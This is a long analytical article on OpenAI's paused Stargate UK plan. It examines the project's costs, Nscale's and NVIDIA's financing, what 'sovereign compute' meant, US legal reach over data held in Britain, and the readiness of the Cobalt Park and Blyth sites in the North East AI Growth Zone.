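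In April 2026, the month in which OpenAI paused Stargate UK, Microsoft agreed to add more than 30,000 NVIDIA chips to what it was already renting at Narvik, according to *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on Nscale's prospectus for its stock market listing. That addition alone was about as large as Stargate UK might eventually have become.

Stargate UK is easier to compare with the American project by cost. The Next Web noted in April 2026 that OpenAI had never disclosed a total investment for Stargate UK, but NVIDIA's UK-wide figures of £11 billion for 120,000 GPUs suggest a rough average of £92,000 per GPU, including buildings and power. At that average, 8,000 GPUs would cost about £730 million and 31,000 about £2.8 billion.

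At the exchange rate in the government's press release, the smaller sum is about $1 billion, close to the cost of the first phase in Norway. The larger is about $3.9 billion, less than 1% of the $500 billion that OpenAI and SoftBank said they intended to spend in the United States. SoftBank's bridge loan for its share of the American project was $40 billion, about ten times what all of Stargate UK might have cost.

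### What could OpenAI have done with it?

OpenAI intended to use the British GPUs for inference, also called serving, which means running its finished models to answer users' requests. Training, by contrast, means creating or improving a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers as it processes large amounts of data.

Training a model and running it both use GPUs, but in different arrangements. To train a large model, a company usually links thousands of GPUs with very fast connections to work on a single job for weeks or months. A single request to a finished model needs far fewer. A company can run many copies of the model in different buildings, or start with a few and add more as demand grows.

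The plan for Stargate UK fits serving models much better. OpenAI expected to spread the GPUs over several sites and gradually add more. It wrote about its models running on "local computing power", and NVIDIA gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, as an example of what the GPUs would serve.

If Nscale had installed 8,000 of these GPUs together, they could also have trained a fairly large model or adapted an existing one for a British customer. Neither OpenAI nor its partners announced plans to do either, though the OpenAI memorandum had mentioned training models as well as using them.

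### Who would buy, own, house and rent the GPUs?

Stargate UK depended on a chain of payments. British organisations would pay OpenAI to use its models, OpenAI would pay rent to Nscale, and Nscale would pay NVIDIA for the GPUs.

The announcements do not specify who would own the GPUs. The most likely owner is Nscale or a company it set up, because Nscale has used that arrangement elsewhere. For a site in Ward County, Texas, Nscale arranged for a separate company to borrow up to $1.85 billion, mainly to install NVIDIA GPUs and the equipment around them. Lenders usually rely on the chips and the rent from them for repayment of this type of loan. Nscale arranged a similar loan of up to $1.2 billion for a co-location site in Madison, North Carolina. If Nscale had also put Stargate UK's machines in rented space, the project would have depended on a landlord as well.

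Without a signed offtake agreement in Britain, Nscale could only tell lenders that OpenAI was interested. It would have had to sign OpenAI up, find another customer or order the chips at its own risk.

The final customers were even less certain. OpenAI mentioned NatWest, Virgin Atlantic and Oxford University as existing users of its technology, but did not connect any of them with Stargate UK. It also did not name any public body or bank that had agreed to use the British GPUs.

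### NVIDIA's stake in Nscale

NVIDIA's £500 million investment in Nscale made it both the seller of the GPUs and an investor in their buyer. When Huang announced the investment, he predicted that Nscale could earn as much as £50 billion in revenue over the next six years, according to BusinessCloud.

NVIDIA then took part in several rounds of fundraising:

- In September 2025 it joined the $1.1 billion round led by Aker. Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reports that Aker put in $285 million in cash and land for a 9.3% stake, which implies that Nscale as a whole was worth about $3.1 billion.
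- A week later it was among the backers of a further $433 million, which Nscale (2025) raised through an agreement that gives investors shares at a later date.
- In March 2026 it invested again, in a round that valued Nscale at about $14.6 billion.
- In September 2026 it agreed to provide $2 billion in financing that can convert into shares. Nscale had at first disclosed only $1 billion of this, according to Dina.

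Nscale's prospectus is the best evidence of the size of NVIDIA's stake, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in one. 杨 reports from the prospectus that NVIDIA owns more than 5% of Nscale, through rights to buy shares that it received in the September 2025 round. The shares carry no votes.

NVIDIA still has considerable influence over Nscale, which depends heavily on it for chips. Although NVIDIA has invested in the company, Nscale's prospectus warns that NVIDIA does not have to give it "priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products".

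### The concern about circular financing

Some investors worry that deals like these are circular. A chip company invests in a customer, which spends the money on the chip company's products. The chip company then reports higher sales that it partly funded itself. If many deals work this way, sales figures can make demand for AI look stronger than it is. If the customer fails, the chip company could also lose money both as an investor and as a supplier.

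Fortune (2025) described this concern in November 2025, when NVIDIA and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion between them in the AI company Anthropic, which would buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Daniel Newman, an analyst at the Futurum Group, summed up investors' doubts by asking, "Is this demand real?"

Stargate UK had the same structure. NVIDIA invested in Nscale, which would buy its GPUs, and has also invested in OpenAI, which would rent them. NVIDIA has since increased its support for OpenAI. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* describes up to $105 billion of NVIDIA credit support tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio, and notes that such commitments increase NVIDIA's exposure if its partners run into trouble.

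NVIDIA says the demand is real and widespread. Fortune quotes Huang as saying, "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI." In forecasting Nscale's revenue, he similarly suggested that NVIDIA was investing in a business that would have plenty of paying customers. The argument has some merit, because a supplier's investment is not a problem if people outside the circle eventually pay enough for the service to cover its cost. Nscale has also raised money from Aker, other investors and lenders. But NVIDIA has invested in, or offered to invest in, all three of the AI companies Huang named, so they are weak evidence of independent demand.

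By a rough calculation, NVIDIA's £500 million investment in Nscale would have nearly paid for the equipment in Stargate UK's first phase, much of which Nscale would have bought from NVIDIA. *'UK is going to be AI superpower', says Nvidia boss*, a summary of press coverage, puts computing and networking at 70% of the £11 billion. That is about £64,000 per GPU, or £510 million for the first phase's 8,000 GPUs. However, NVIDIA did not set the money aside for this equipment, and Nscale had larger projects to spend it on.

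## What did "sovereign compute" mean in this deal?

In OpenAI's announcement, "sovereign" meant mainly that the computers would be in Britain. OpenAI wrote that Stargate UK "strengthens the UK's sovereign compute capabilities" and called the GPUs it might rent "sovereign capacity", but did not define either phrase. The only benefit it linked to them was that customers who care about jurisdiction could use its models on computers in Britain.

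The British government had already published a definition of sovereign compute that Stargate UK did not meet. Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan reserved the term for capacity that the public sector owns or allocates, so Stargate UK would have counted only as domestic compute. Clifford argued that ministers should be able to direct sovereign compute to national priorities "quickly and independently", and that critical services should keep their access "in times of market disruption". The government used the term in the same way in its response to Clifford, when it promised to expand public "sovereign compute capacity" at least 20-fold by 2030.

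### How else OpenAI and ministers used the word

OpenAI and DSIT had used "sovereign" more loosely in their July memorandum, in phrases that aren't about where computers process data. The text DSIT published mentions "sovereign AI", "sovereign solutions to the UK's hardest problems" in areas such as justice and defence, and "UK sovereign capability", which the two sides thought important for the economic benefits of AI.

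Clifford's slogan, that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", set a higher standard. He wanted British companies at the frontier of AI, and thought the government would have to help create them. Running an American company's models on American chips near Newcastle would have made Britain a better-equipped customer, but would not have put a British company at the frontier. Nscale might have become a national champion in data centres, as Jensen Huang suggested, but not in AI models.

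Later official definitions were broader. Kendall (2025) told the House of Commons science committee in December that Britain would have sovereign capability if it had "what it needs to become a global leader" in the technology. This is a goal and can't be used to test whether a particular project is sovereign. In a March 2026 answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, the junior technology minister, said there was "no single internationally agreed definition". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government has also resisted, on national security grounds, listing the capabilities it wants to keep sovereign.

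The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, complained in a debate that month that the Action Plan mentions sovereign AI and sovereign compute repeatedly "without defining them" (Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026)). She was right about sovereign AI, but Clifford did define sovereign compute. Ministers and companies have often used the term without following his definition.

### Six kinds of control

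A country can control computing capacity in some respects and not in others. The table shows how far Britain would have controlled Stargate UK.

| Kind of control | British? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where the machines are | Yes | OpenAI expected to use several British sites, though it named only Cobalt Park |
| Whose law applies | Partly | British law would apply at the sites, but US law would still apply to OpenAI |
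| Who owns the data centres | Probably | Nscale is a British company, but the partners did not say who would own the buildings or the GPUs |
| Who makes the chips | No | NVIDIA is American, although it uses some designs from Arm |
| Who controls the model and its updates | No | OpenAI did not offer British customers or ministers any control over its models |
| Who has priority when capacity is short | Unknown | The partners did not publish any rule |

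Within days of the launch, the defence technology site Resilience Media questioned the "sovereign" label in *OpenAI Launches Stargate UK With the Promise of Sovereign AI Infrastructure*. Its main objection was that Britain would still depend on American technology and money, since NVIDIA was both supplying the chips and taking a stake in Nscale.

Control of the model may matter more to users than ownership of the chips. OpenAI keeps its leading models private, so customers send requests to a model that OpenAI runs. OpenAI decides when to update or retire the model and which requests it should refuse. A hospital that had tested one version might have to repeat the tests when OpenAI replaced it. The partners did not say whether British customers could keep an older version for longer.

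Priority access to computing power would matter most in a crisis. OpenAI's phrase "in the UK, for the UK" suggests that British users would come first, but OpenAI did not promise to reserve any GPUs for them. If demand for ChatGPT suddenly rose elsewhere, the company might have wanted to use its British machines to meet it. Public ownership would let ministers put hospitals first. A contract with a private supplier could do much the same if it guaranteed a minimum capacity.

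### How US law can apply to data in Britain

American investigators can sometimes obtain data that an American company stores abroad. The main law on this is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018. It covers providers of electronic communications and of remote computing, which broadly means storing or processing data for the public. OpenAI's services probably qualify.

Justia's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2021) gives the text of the rule. A provider must comply with its legal obligations to preserve or disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The test is therefore whether the company can obtain the data. Investigators still need a warrant or another valid legal order to get data from a company's foreign servers.

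The same Act allows the United States to make data-access agreements with other countries. Barr and Patel, then the US attorney general and British home secretary, signed one in October 2019, and it took effect in 2022. The agreement, published by the US Department of Justice as *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom and Northern Ireland*, lets investigators in either country send orders directly to companies in the other in serious crime cases. Before that, they usually had to ask the other government for help, which was slower.

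The agreement's limits would protect many users of Stargate UK. According to The Record, American authorities may not use the agreement to target "persons located in the UK". A version released by the US Department of Justice (2020) also protects "any governmental entity or authority of the state", which would cover a court and probably an NHS hospital.

However, these limits apply only to orders that American authorities make under the agreement, and the legal site LexBlog points out that they may still try to compel a provider to hand over data by other routes. A prosecutor could serve an ordinary American warrant on OpenAI in the United States and rely on the CLOUD Act's rule about control. OpenAI could challenge the warrant in court, but the data's location in Britain would not be enough on its own to defeat it.

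British ministers think the risk is manageable. Narayan (2026) wrote to Onwurah in April that the government had assessed American laws on access to data, including the CLOUD Act, before approving certain transfers of personal data to the United States. Organisations making other transfers must use alternative safeguards, such as standard contract terms. British data protection law therefore already allows many organisations to send personal data to American servers, though some would want British machines because of contracts, public concern or stricter rules in their sector.

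### Would a British operator have made a difference?

Using Nscale would have helped only if Nscale, and not OpenAI, had controlled the customers' data. The partners described no such arrangement. OpenAI was to rent the GPUs and run its models on them, so requests would normally have passed through software that OpenAI controlled. American investigators could then have approached OpenAI without involving Nscale.

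US authorities might also have been able to approach Nscale. According to Statewatch's *USA UK Cloud agreement*, the agreement covers companies that offer computing services to the public and companies that process or store data for such companies. Nscale would probably have been in the second group when it worked for OpenAI. A US Department of Justice team checks American orders under the agreement and sends them directly to British providers. The limits on targeting people in Britain would apply to these orders.

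Nscale also does business in the United States, including at sites in Texas and North Carolina, which might give American courts power over it. How much would depend on which company in the group held the data.

The data could have been better protected if Nscale or a public body had run the model on a closed system where OpenAI could not see the requests or answers. The data might then have been outside OpenAI's control as well as physically in Britain. Keeping less data would also help, because a company cannot hand over conversations it has deleted.

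### What OpenAI offers in Britain without Stargate UK

On 24 October 2025, just over five weeks after announcing Stargate UK, OpenAI launched a more modest service called UK data residency, which let organisations choose to have OpenAI store their data in Britain. It was available for the versions of ChatGPT sold to large organisations and universities, and for OpenAI's API, which developers use to connect their own software to its models. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) describes the service as "separate from Stargate UK".

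David Lammy, the deputy prime minister and justice secretary, presented OpenAI's UK data residency service as a "sovereign capability", according to Digital Watch's *UK data stays in the UK as OpenAI rolls out residency*. By then, "sovereign" was being used for both data storage on a commercial service and a plan for thousands of GPUs.

Data residency controls where OpenAI stores material such as conversations and uploaded files, but not where the model runs. A second option, inference residency, keeps GPU processing within a chosen region. OpenAI introduced it for the United States and Europe in January 2026, according to an update to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). The United Arab Emirates followed in August. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* suggests that the country had enough demand and infrastructure to justify local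 GPUs.

Britain was still not on the list in late October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. "Europe" there means the European Economic Area and Switzerland, so it excludes the UK. The API had the same gap in November. OpenAI lists the UK in its developer guide as a region for storage but not processing, and warns that in such regions it may process and temporarily store customers' content elsewhere.

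The service has some other limits:

- API customers who choose the UK need OpenAI's approval for special limits on the content it keeps to check for abuse. It normally keeps this content for up to 30 days.
- OpenAI adds 10% to the API price of eligible models released since 5 March 2026. Large organisations using ChatGPT do not pay extra.
- Account details, billing information and usage statistics may leave the UK.
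- For ChatGPT Business, a version for smaller organisations, OpenAI keeps safety and abuse-monitoring data in the United States whichever region the customer chooses, as OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored* explains.

A bank that only has to keep its saved records in Britain may not need anything more than OpenAI's standard service. A university doing research with data that must never leave the country needs more, because the standard service does not guarantee that the model will run in Britain. An organisation willing to have its data processed in the EU could use OpenAI's European region, but its data would then be under another legal system. National security agencies usually need separate, tightly controlled systems, and OpenAI did not explain how Stargate UK would provide them.

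Running the models in Britain was therefore the main practical benefit Stargate UK could still have added. OpenAI might not have needed 8,000 GPUs to offer this, since it could have started with far fewer for the customers who required it.

### Following a court document through the system

The Ministry of Justice was the first customer for UK data residency, as part of an agreement to give 2,500 staff access to ChatGPT. Suppose a court service official uploads a witness statement as a PDF and asks for a summary. The table compares the current service with a version of Stargate UK with the same terms as OpenAI's inference residency in other regions. The ministry may have negotiated different terms.

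| Step | With UK data residency | With Stargate UK as well |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in and routing the request | May happen outside the UK | May happen outside the UK |
| Extracting the text from the PDF | May happen outside the UK | May happen outside the UK |
| Writing the summary on a GPU | May happen outside the UK | Happens in the UK |
| Saving the file and the conversation | Happens in the UK | Happens in the UK |

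Local GPUs would have changed only one step, though an important one. OpenAI's guarantee does not cover the ordinary processors that handle jobs such as reading PDFs, so the text of the statement could still have left the country before it reached the GPUs. To keep everything in Britain, the ministry would have needed stricter terms than OpenAI normally offers.

American investigators could not use the UK–US agreement to target the ministry, because it is part of the British state. They could still seek an ordinary warrant to get the saved conversation from OpenAI, with or without Stargate UK. If OpenAI had agreed not to keep the content, it would usually have much less to hand over.

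### The case for hosting OpenAI's models in Britain

OpenAI argued that some public bodies and regulated companies cannot use a model that runs outside the UK, or would find it much harder to get approval for one. Stargate UK could have helped them, even though the US would have kept some legal power over OpenAI, because many rules concern only where an organisation processes its data.

Ministers have emphasised access to the best models. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan acknowledges that American companies provide most of the most capable, or "frontier", models. He said the government wanted Britain to be able to use the world's best models while it expanded computing capacity at home. Onwurah told parliament that Britain has no large language model of its own, so refusing American models would leave public services with weaker tools, at least for now.

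Clifford's wider economic argument was that domestic data centres would bring jobs, investment and new AI businesses. He also wanted the "learning by doing" that comes with more computing power to happen in Britain. Nscale's engineers would have learned how to run a large cluster of modern GPUs. But OpenAI planned to use the machines to run finished models, so British researchers would have learned little from them about building models. The training courses OpenAI promised did not require GPUs in Britain.

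Speed is a weaker reason. A shorter distance reduces latency, the delay before a response starts to arrive. But a signal can cross the Atlantic and return in under a tenth of a second, while a model may take several seconds to write a long answer. The shorter delay could matter for live speech or software that makes many requests in a row, but most people asking for a summary would not notice it. OpenAI did not mention latency in its announcement.

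### The case against, and the restrictions of June 2026

Critics of the arrangement worry that Britain already relies too heavily on a few American companies. In the March debate, Onwurah cited findings by the Competition and Markets Authority that Amazon had 40% to 50% of the British cloud market and Microsoft about 30%. Stargate UK would have used different companies for much of the work, but two of the three partners were American.

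Claudio Corbetta, chief executive of the web-hosting company team.blue, told Verdict that sovereignty "goes beyond infrastructure capacity" for small businesses, because they want to know whose law applies to their data. Team.blue's research found that 73% of small and medium-sized businesses in the UK and Ireland were concerned about storing their data in the United States. The company has a commercial interest in these concerns, but Corbetta is right to distinguish infrastructure capacity from legal jurisdiction.

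The debate changed on 12 June 2026, when the American government barred Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the newest AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff, and that the company disabled both models for everyone in response.

Two weeks later, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to customers that American officials had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but did not want government approval of customers to become "the long-term default", according to a statement carried by WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

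Stargate UK would not have protected British users from either type of restriction, because neither depended on where the models ran. The Anthropic ban depended on the user's nationality, and the OpenAI limits depended on whether officials had approved the customer.

Both restrictions were short and applied to new models that few organisations could yet have depended on. Fortune (2026) later reported that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 at the end of June, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted the limits on GPT-5.6. Even so, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach "volatile". A two-week gap would be a nuisance for a researcher, but it could be serious for a court or hospital that used a model in its daily work.

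The British government responded cautiously at first. A minister told the House of Lords that the government was in touch with Washington and "monitoring the situation closely" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*).

In a July report, Onwurah's committee used the restrictions to criticise the government's idea of "sovereignty as leverage", which holds that Britain can have a sovereign capability without owning every part of the technology, if it has something other countries need. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* quotes Onwurah as saying that leverage might not be enough, and that Britain risked "having its access cut off at the whim of its partners". eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* concludes that computing capacity does not guarantee continued access to frontier models, which is the point most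 relevant to Stargate UK.

The leverage argument still has some merit, because building a competitive British model, the chips to run it and the data centres to house it would be extremely expensive, and Britain would probably still need foreign suppliers. But Stargate UK would have given Britain little leverage, because OpenAI could have served most of its British customers from other countries, and they could not have run its models without its permission.

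Ministers have started to support British alternatives. The government's Sovereign AI Fund has about £500 million for investments, research and other support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). That is about the same as NVIDIA's first investment in Nscale. Kendall had also promised up to £100 million to buy AI hardware from British start-ups once the hardware performs well enough, and hoped eventually to see British chips in the AI Growth Zones. On 30 July 2026, the government announced that the fund had invested in OLIX, a London AI chip designer that was still developing its technology.

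## Where was Stargate UK to be built, and how ready were the sites?

Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside, near Newcastle, was the only site that OpenAI and its partners named for Stargate UK. OpenAI expected to use "a number of sites" but did not say how many, where the others were, or how many GPUs each would hold. The UK government expected Cobalt Park to host "some of the initial deployment", which could mean most of the first 8,000 GPUs or only a few racks.

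Officials soon described the plan more firmly. *North East AI Growth Zone taskforce launched*, a UK government press release of 24 September 2025, said the first phase "will see up to 8,000 NVIDIA GPUs deployed early next year", with Cobalt Park among the "key sites". North Tyneside Council's version, published under the same title, omits "up to". Residents who read it could reasonably have expected thousands of GPUs nearby within months.

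### What Cobalt Park had to offer

Cobalt Park is mainly an office park, and the accounting software company Sage has its headquarters there. The park's director, Guy Marsden, called it one of the largest out-of-town business parks in the UK, with 2.2 million square feet of offices. He also advertised "ready-to-use data centres", direct connections to undersea internet cables, and "a clear pathway to expand power to around 500 MVA".

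MVA stands for megavolt-amperes, a unit for the capacity of electrical equipment. For a data centre, 500 MVA would supply a little under 500 megawatts. That is close to what the government required of sites applying to become AI Growth Zones, and about seven times the estimated 67 megawatts needed for all 31,000 Stargate UK GPUs. But Marsden was describing power the park might get in future, and he had an interest in attracting tenants. He did not say how much power the park had available in September 2025.

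OpenAI was considering using the first GPUs between January and March 2026, at most six and a half months after the announcement. Developers can rarely get permission for a large data centre and build it that quickly, so Nscale would almost certainly have had to put these first GPUs in an existing data centre.

This was possible in principle. Some of the first 8,000 GPUs could have gone to other sites. But all 8,000 would have needed as much power as the region's co-location data centres had in total in 2024, and other customers were presumably using part of that. The building would also have needed suitable cooling, because NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell systems generally use liquid cooling, which many older data centres lack. Neither Nscale nor Cobalt Park announced a lease or a reservation of space or power for Stargate UK.

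### The North East AI Growth Zone

The UK government announced the North East AI Growth Zone together with Stargate UK. The zone consists of Cobalt Park and a much larger development site at Cambois, a village near Blyth in Northumberland. The government had invited expressions of interest in growth zones in February 2025 and opened formal applications on 30 April. Place North East's *AI growth zone announced for North East* reported that another candidate, Teesworks in Redcar, missed out during a dispute with BP, which was planning a hydrogen plant there.

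Designation brings help with planning and power, and later the electricity discounts. The UK government reserves these discounts for areas where extra demand would help the energy system. A developer still needs planning permission, a grid connection and investors.

Liz Kendall and the North East mayor, Kim McGuinness, launched a taskforce for the zone on 24 September. Its members included Nscale, local universities and training providers. The government expected "spades in the ground within weeks" and wanted the taskforce to focus on "unblocking planning issues, securing further investment and ensuring energy access". Evidently some of these problems remained at one or both sites.

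The taskforce met for the second time on 12 May 2026, a month after OpenAI paused Stargate UK. The North East Combined Authority's *North East AI drive to boost local skills and business growth opportunities* (2026) covers training for schoolchildren, teachers and workers, with £750,000 from the mayor. The training did not depend on OpenAI's GPUs at Cobalt Park.

Designation as an AI growth zone does not seem to have sped up planning everywhere. South Oxfordshire, which contains the first zone, Culham, granted one relevant planning permission in 2025, down from five in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. This is a crude measure, because a single permission can cover a whole campus.

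### Blyth was a separate project

Blackstone's data centre campus at Blyth was never part of Stargate UK, as the UK Government made clear at the time, but journalists still confuse the two. The Independent's *OpenAI says energy costs and regulation hold back major UK investment* (2026), published after the pause, lists both Cobalt Park and Blyth as expected Stargate UK sites.

The government made this mistake easy to make by announcing the two projects in one release and putting them in one zone. It also described the zone as a single data centre, writing that the zone "as a whole" would reach 1.1 gigawatts, "making it one of the biggest data centres in Europe".

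| | Cobalt Park | Blyth (Cambois) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of site | Business park with existing data centres | Development site for a new campus |
| Companies | Nscale, OpenAI and NVIDIA, for part of Stargate UK | Blackstone and QTS |
| Investment announced | No figure for Stargate UK | £10 billion |
| Planning | No application for Stargate UK reported | Permission for ten data centres in March 2025 |
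| Timing given in September 2025 | First GPUs in early 2026 | Opening in 2028 |

Blyth had already lost a planned battery factory with 3,000 jobs when Britishvolt, the start-up behind it, collapsed in January 2023 (Corner, 2026, *Is Blyth’s data centre another false dawn?*). An Australian company, Recharge Industries, agreed to buy Britishvolt but did not pay in full. The receivers sold the site to Blackstone in 2024, and it became the planned location of a £10 billion data centre.

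Place North East reported that the scheme, run by the Blackstone-owned company Renaissance Land, would cover 6 million square feet. QTS, a data centre company also owned by Blackstone, would operate it. The developers applied for permission to build the first phase in August 2025. The council had already approved ten data centres on the site that March, so the earlier permission was probably in outline, with detailed designs to follow.

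Blyth was therefore much further along than Cobalt Park when the government announced the zone. It had an owner, an operator and planning permission.

### Where the £30 billion came from

The government's headline figure of "up to £30 billion in private investment" combines £10 billion for Blackstone's project with £20 billion that had no investor.

Even the £10 billion was less certain than the government made it sound. Ministers wrote that Blackstone had "already committed" the money, but in the same release James Seppala, the chairman of Blackstone Europe, called it "£10 billion of projected investment by Blackstone funds", which could change with costs, customers and the pace of building. The project began about a year before the growth zone, so the zone did not attract Blackstone to Blyth, although Seppala hoped it would speed up the work.

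The other £20 billion was a "potential" investment from "future partners", which the North East Combined Authority, the regional body led by McGuinness, expected "in the years ahead". The Guardian asked the government who these partners were and how it had calculated the figure. The government declined to give details, saying only that the figure was the most investment the site could theoretically absorb, according to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site that summarised the Guardian's investigation.

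The government gave a fuller answer to the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, saying that £20 billion was the additional cost of building the data centres and buying the computers needed to use 1.1 gigawatts of power. A cost on its own is not evidence that anyone had committed to spend the money.

The £30 billion total is a reasonable estimate of cost, though this doesn't show that anyone intended to spend it. For 1.1 gigawatts, it works out to about £27 million per megawatt. NVIDIA's figures for its British plans, combined with the power estimate for Loughton, suggest about £42 million per megawatt, so filling the zone with NVIDIA's newest chips might cost more than £30 billion.

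It is also unclear whether the £20 billion included Stargate UK. The government mentioned the sum in connection with Blyth and then introduced Stargate UK separately, without a figure. Stargate UK's first phase, at roughly £730 million across all sites, would have been less than 4% of the £20 billion.

Some local coverage lost the word "potential". Prolific North's *£30bn investment and 5,000 jobs promised* described it as investment that the government had "promised".

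### The 5,000 jobs

The jobs figure appears to have come from the developer of Blackstone's part of the zone. In September 2024, a year before the zone existed, the government said the Blyth project would create more than 4,000 jobs. When Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, asked where that number came from, the government named Northumberland County Council. The campaign group Foxglove (2026) then asked the council, which named the developer, QTS.

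Foxglove found that the government then scaled the Cambois estimate to produce a figure of 5,000 jobs for a growth zone in South Wales. EuropeanPowell (2026), in *Zoned by the Applicants*, reports that it did the same to get 3,400 for Lanarkshire in Scotland. EuropeanPowell is a blogger who is critical of the zones and advised Spotlight on Corruption on its report about them. He writes that the technology department has acknowledged that both the 4,000 and the 5,000 came from the developer.

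A minister has since said that 1,200 of the 1,600 direct jobs in the North East would be in construction. That leaves about 400 permanent jobs, or 40 for each of the ten data centres at Blyth. The rest of the 5,000 jobs would have to be indirect, for example at suppliers.

The combined authority listed the permanent jobs as site services, shift management, mechanical and electrical work, security and administration. In September 2025, the government had also mentioned data engineering, AI research and AI safety. These last three kinds of work might come later if AI companies moved to the region, but data centre staff do not usually do them.

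The combined authority made two incompatible claims about jobs on one page. It wrote that the zone would "unlock more than 5,000 new jobs", and further down that the investment "could create up to 5,000 jobs in the long term". The second claim is more cautious and makes the jobs conditional on the investment arriving. None of the partners gave a separate jobs figure for Stargate UK.

### The 1.1 gigawatts

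The government wrote in September 2025 that the zone would reach 1.1 gigawatts "in the next 6 years", or by about 2031. That is more than two-thirds of Great Britain's co-location capacity in 2024. At its maximum of 31,000 GPUs, Stargate UK would have needed about 6% of the zone's planned capacity.

Ministers did not say how much of the power would go to each location or who would supply it. They pointed to the region's wind farms, plans for solar power and battery storage. These could provide clean electricity, but a data centre also needs a connection large enough to receive it. In July 2026, a government spokesperson stood by the figure of 1.1 gigawatts and said more than 400 megawatts would be ready by 2028.

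### Planning and power at Cobalt Park

The Next Web reported in July 2026 that no one had applied for planning permission or started construction for Stargate UK at Cobalt Park. This is strong evidence that the larger version of the project was not under way, but weaker evidence about the first phase, because Nscale might not have needed planning permission to install GPUs in an existing data centre. EuropeanPowell writes that the region had no plans for data centres beyond the ten at Blyth, which would also fit a plan to use existing buildings.

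Power was a bigger obstacle. The Guardian obtained documents from the National Energy System Operator, the public body that plans and runs Britain's electricity system. According to ITHome, they show that Cobalt Park had no connection to the national grid. This probably refers to the high-voltage transmission network, since the park's existing data centres must already get electricity, most likely from the local network.

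The documents also mention an alternative plan for a private power supply, but officials blacked out the details. The public therefore can't judge whether the plan was a workable way for the park to reach 500 MVA, how much it would have cost or how long it would have taken.

The leader of the Conservative opposition in North Tyneside told the Guardian that local infrastructure could not support a computing project of this size, and that Stargate UK was now very unlikely to come to the area. His party opposes the Labour government that announced the project, but the grid documents support his concern about electricity supply.

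### Did OpenAI visit?

OpenAI "apparently" did not visit Cobalt Park before announcing Stargate UK, The Next Web reported in a July article that relied on the Guardian. When the Guardian asked whether anyone had gone, OpenAI did not answer the question and repeated its April statement that it might return to the project when conditions improved. The Next Web also described a scaffolding yard where Nscale was supposed to be building, but that was at Loughton, the site of Nscale's separate project with Microsoft.

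The Guardian also used freedom of information requests to find out whom the companies had met. ITHome reports that:

- OpenAI and Nscale had not met the local authorities in North Tyneside
- NVIDIA had been in contact with the North East Combined Authority, which coordinates development at the park, but only in February 2026
- Nscale said that its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside, but did not say whether he or she had met any officials there

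These records would not show a private meeting between Nscale and a data centre owner, because freedom of information law covers public bodies. The government named Nscale as a member of the taskforce in September 2025 and said that Kendall and McGuinness would bring businesses together that day to discuss the sites. If Nscale attended, it met the regional mayor within eight days of the announcement, but the records did not count this as a meeting.

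OpenAI also may not have needed to visit so early. Finding the building and its power supply would have been Nscale's job. A large customer might well inspect a site before signing a contract, but OpenAI had not reached that stage. The lack of a visit is better evidence of an early-stage plan than of carelessness by OpenAI.

Unnamed people familiar with the preparations told the Guardian that the government had hurriedly approached Nscale and OpenAI before Donald Trump's visit and asked them to set up Stargate UK at Cobalt Park. One said ministers urgently needed a big announcement. Another said the government had practically forced Nscale to take part and that the project never had a realistic chance.

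This is the most direct evidence so far that ministers brought the companies together in Britain, and it would explain why nobody seems to have prepared the site. But the Guardian's sources are anonymous, and people close to the companies would have had reason to blame the government once the project stalled. OpenAI and Nscale were also already partners in Norway.

The government did not address these claims in the response that ITHome carried. Its spokesperson said that work on the zone was progressing and that the taskforce was coordinating planning, investment and training.

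### Who was consulted?

The Conservative leader in North Tyneside said the announcement had taken everyone by surprise and no one had discussed it with them beforehand. But Karen Clark, North Tyneside's elected mayor, must have known something before publication, because the combined authority's announcement on 16 September includes a statement from her calling the data centre campus at Cobalt "a crucial site" in the growth zone. Her statement did not mention OpenAI, Nscale or Stargate UK.

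Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, published on 27 October 2026, suggests that limited local involvement was normal. It found that 84% of ministers' meetings with outside organisations about data centres from July 2024 to June 2026 were with businesses or trade associations. Ministers met no environmental groups and two community groups, both after deciding to put growth zones in those groups' areas. Ministers and the most senior civil servants held one meeting with local authorities before designating their areas as growth zones.

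EuropeanPowell writes that the records show no contact between the North East councils and ministers or the most senior officials before designation, apart from the formal application. QTS did much of the work of informing residents about Blyth and sent out 115,000 leaflets. The government held no national public consultation on the zones, and by October 2026 had not published a national assessment of their environmental and social effects.

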